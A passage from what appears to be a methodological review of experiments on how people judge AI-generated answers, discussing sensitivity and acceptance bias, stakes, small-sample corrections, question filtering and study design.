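Opposing explanations cut agreement with wrong verdicts from 65% with a single explanation to 44%, mostly by making people less willing to side with GPT-3.5. People's sensitivity to whether a verdict was right hardly changed (0.76 against 0.74). *Justified or Just Convincing?*, a 2026 paper, proposes a measure of whether justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It finds the same pattern in earlier work, where several remedies reduced overreliance without making people better at knowing when to rely on the AI.

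The experiment gives good evidence that explanations make people more inclined to accept an answer than passages do, but little evidence that they make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A rough calculation from the published spreads puts the gap in *c*, which measures willingness to accept, at more than two and a half times its standard error. The gap in sensitivity (0.91 for passages, 0.74 for explanations) is about half its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

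The figure for passages also needs caution, because people in that group had no verdict to accept or reject. The 46% is how often they reached the same wrong conclusion as the AI on their own. Even people who saw only the claim have a sensitivity of 0.25 by this measure, because anyone who knows a little will agree with right verdicts more often than with wrong ones. The 0.91 measures how well people judge claims from passages, not how well they would spot a wrong verdict on the screen.

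The group with both aids did see the verdict, and had about the same sensitivity as the passages group but a stronger lean towards accepting. This suggests that a verdict shown beside passages mainly persuades, though the figures are rough, with 16 people per group. A new study can avoid the problem by showing the AI's answer to every group being compared on error detection.

Berger and colleagues show that leaning towards acceptance raises average accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and lowers it when the person is more accurate. How readily people should accept answers also depends on the stakes. If accepting a right answer earns as much as accepting a wrong one loses, as in the experiment by González and colleagues, a worker gains on average by accepting any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right. If accepting a wrong answer loses nine times as much as accepting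 a right one earns, the threshold rises to 90%. A study should use stakes close to the real ones, because payment partly determines how willing people are to accept answers. The bonus also shouldn't stop at zero, as it did in González and colleagues' experiment, because a worker whose bonus has reached zero loses nothing by accepting wrong answers.

Sensitivity figures from different studies aren't directly comparable. Berger and colleagues count only cases where a person had already answered and the AI then disagreed. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about +0.63. They leaned strongly towards keeping their own answers, while people in the study by Si and colleagues leaned towards the AI.

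Small numbers of wrong answers also cause a practical problem. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, each person saw only four or five claims with a wrong verdict. If someone agrees with all of them, *F* is 100% and z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which studies whether people can tell chatbots from humans, uses a standard correction that adds half a case to the count and one to the total, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. This makes z finite, but one different decision would still change the rate from 90% to 70%. Estimates for individual people therefore need far more wrong answers than most experiments have included.

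### Filtered questions, ratings and other people's questions

Researchers usually filter their test questions, and each filter can change the result. González and colleagues dropped right answers whose passage didn't justify them, such as a correct answer about who plays Oscar in *The Office* with a passage that says only that the actor is Cuban-American. This makes sense for a study of whether good evidence helps, but users of a finished product would also see right answers with useless passages, and might reject them.

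Suppose one right answer in ten has a useless passage, and people accept 85% of right answers with a good passage and 50% of those with a useless one. A study that filtered out the answers with useless passages would report that people accept 85% of right answers, while users would accept 81.5%. A company should keep those answers in the test and report them separately.

The researchers also removed answers of the wrong type, such as a place given for a date. Almost anyone would catch these mistakes, so without them every group appears to catch a smaller share of errors than it would in real use. Removing them may also hide a benefit of the simplest display, since people can reject such answers without evidence.

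Asking people whether a display helped them is easier than any of this, but in that experiment helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to people's decisions. Ratings are more useful for finding out whether a screen is confusing or slow.

A harder problem to fix is that participants in most of these experiments judged answers to questions they hadn't asked, so they may miss errors that the person asking would catch. González and colleagues give the example "When was King Kong released?", which doesn't specify which film the person means. The person who typed it knew, and would notice at once if the passage was about the wrong film. González and colleagues dropped such questions as ambiguous.

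Letting participants ask their own questions brings that knowledge back, but researchers can't choose how many answers are wrong or check the labels in advance. They would have to save every answer, have experts label it afterwards, and recruit enough people to even out chance differences between the groups' questions. An easier compromise is to give everyone the same realistic task, such as choosing a car for a family of five, and let them ask the system their own questions about it. Experts can then check the answers against one fixed set of documents.
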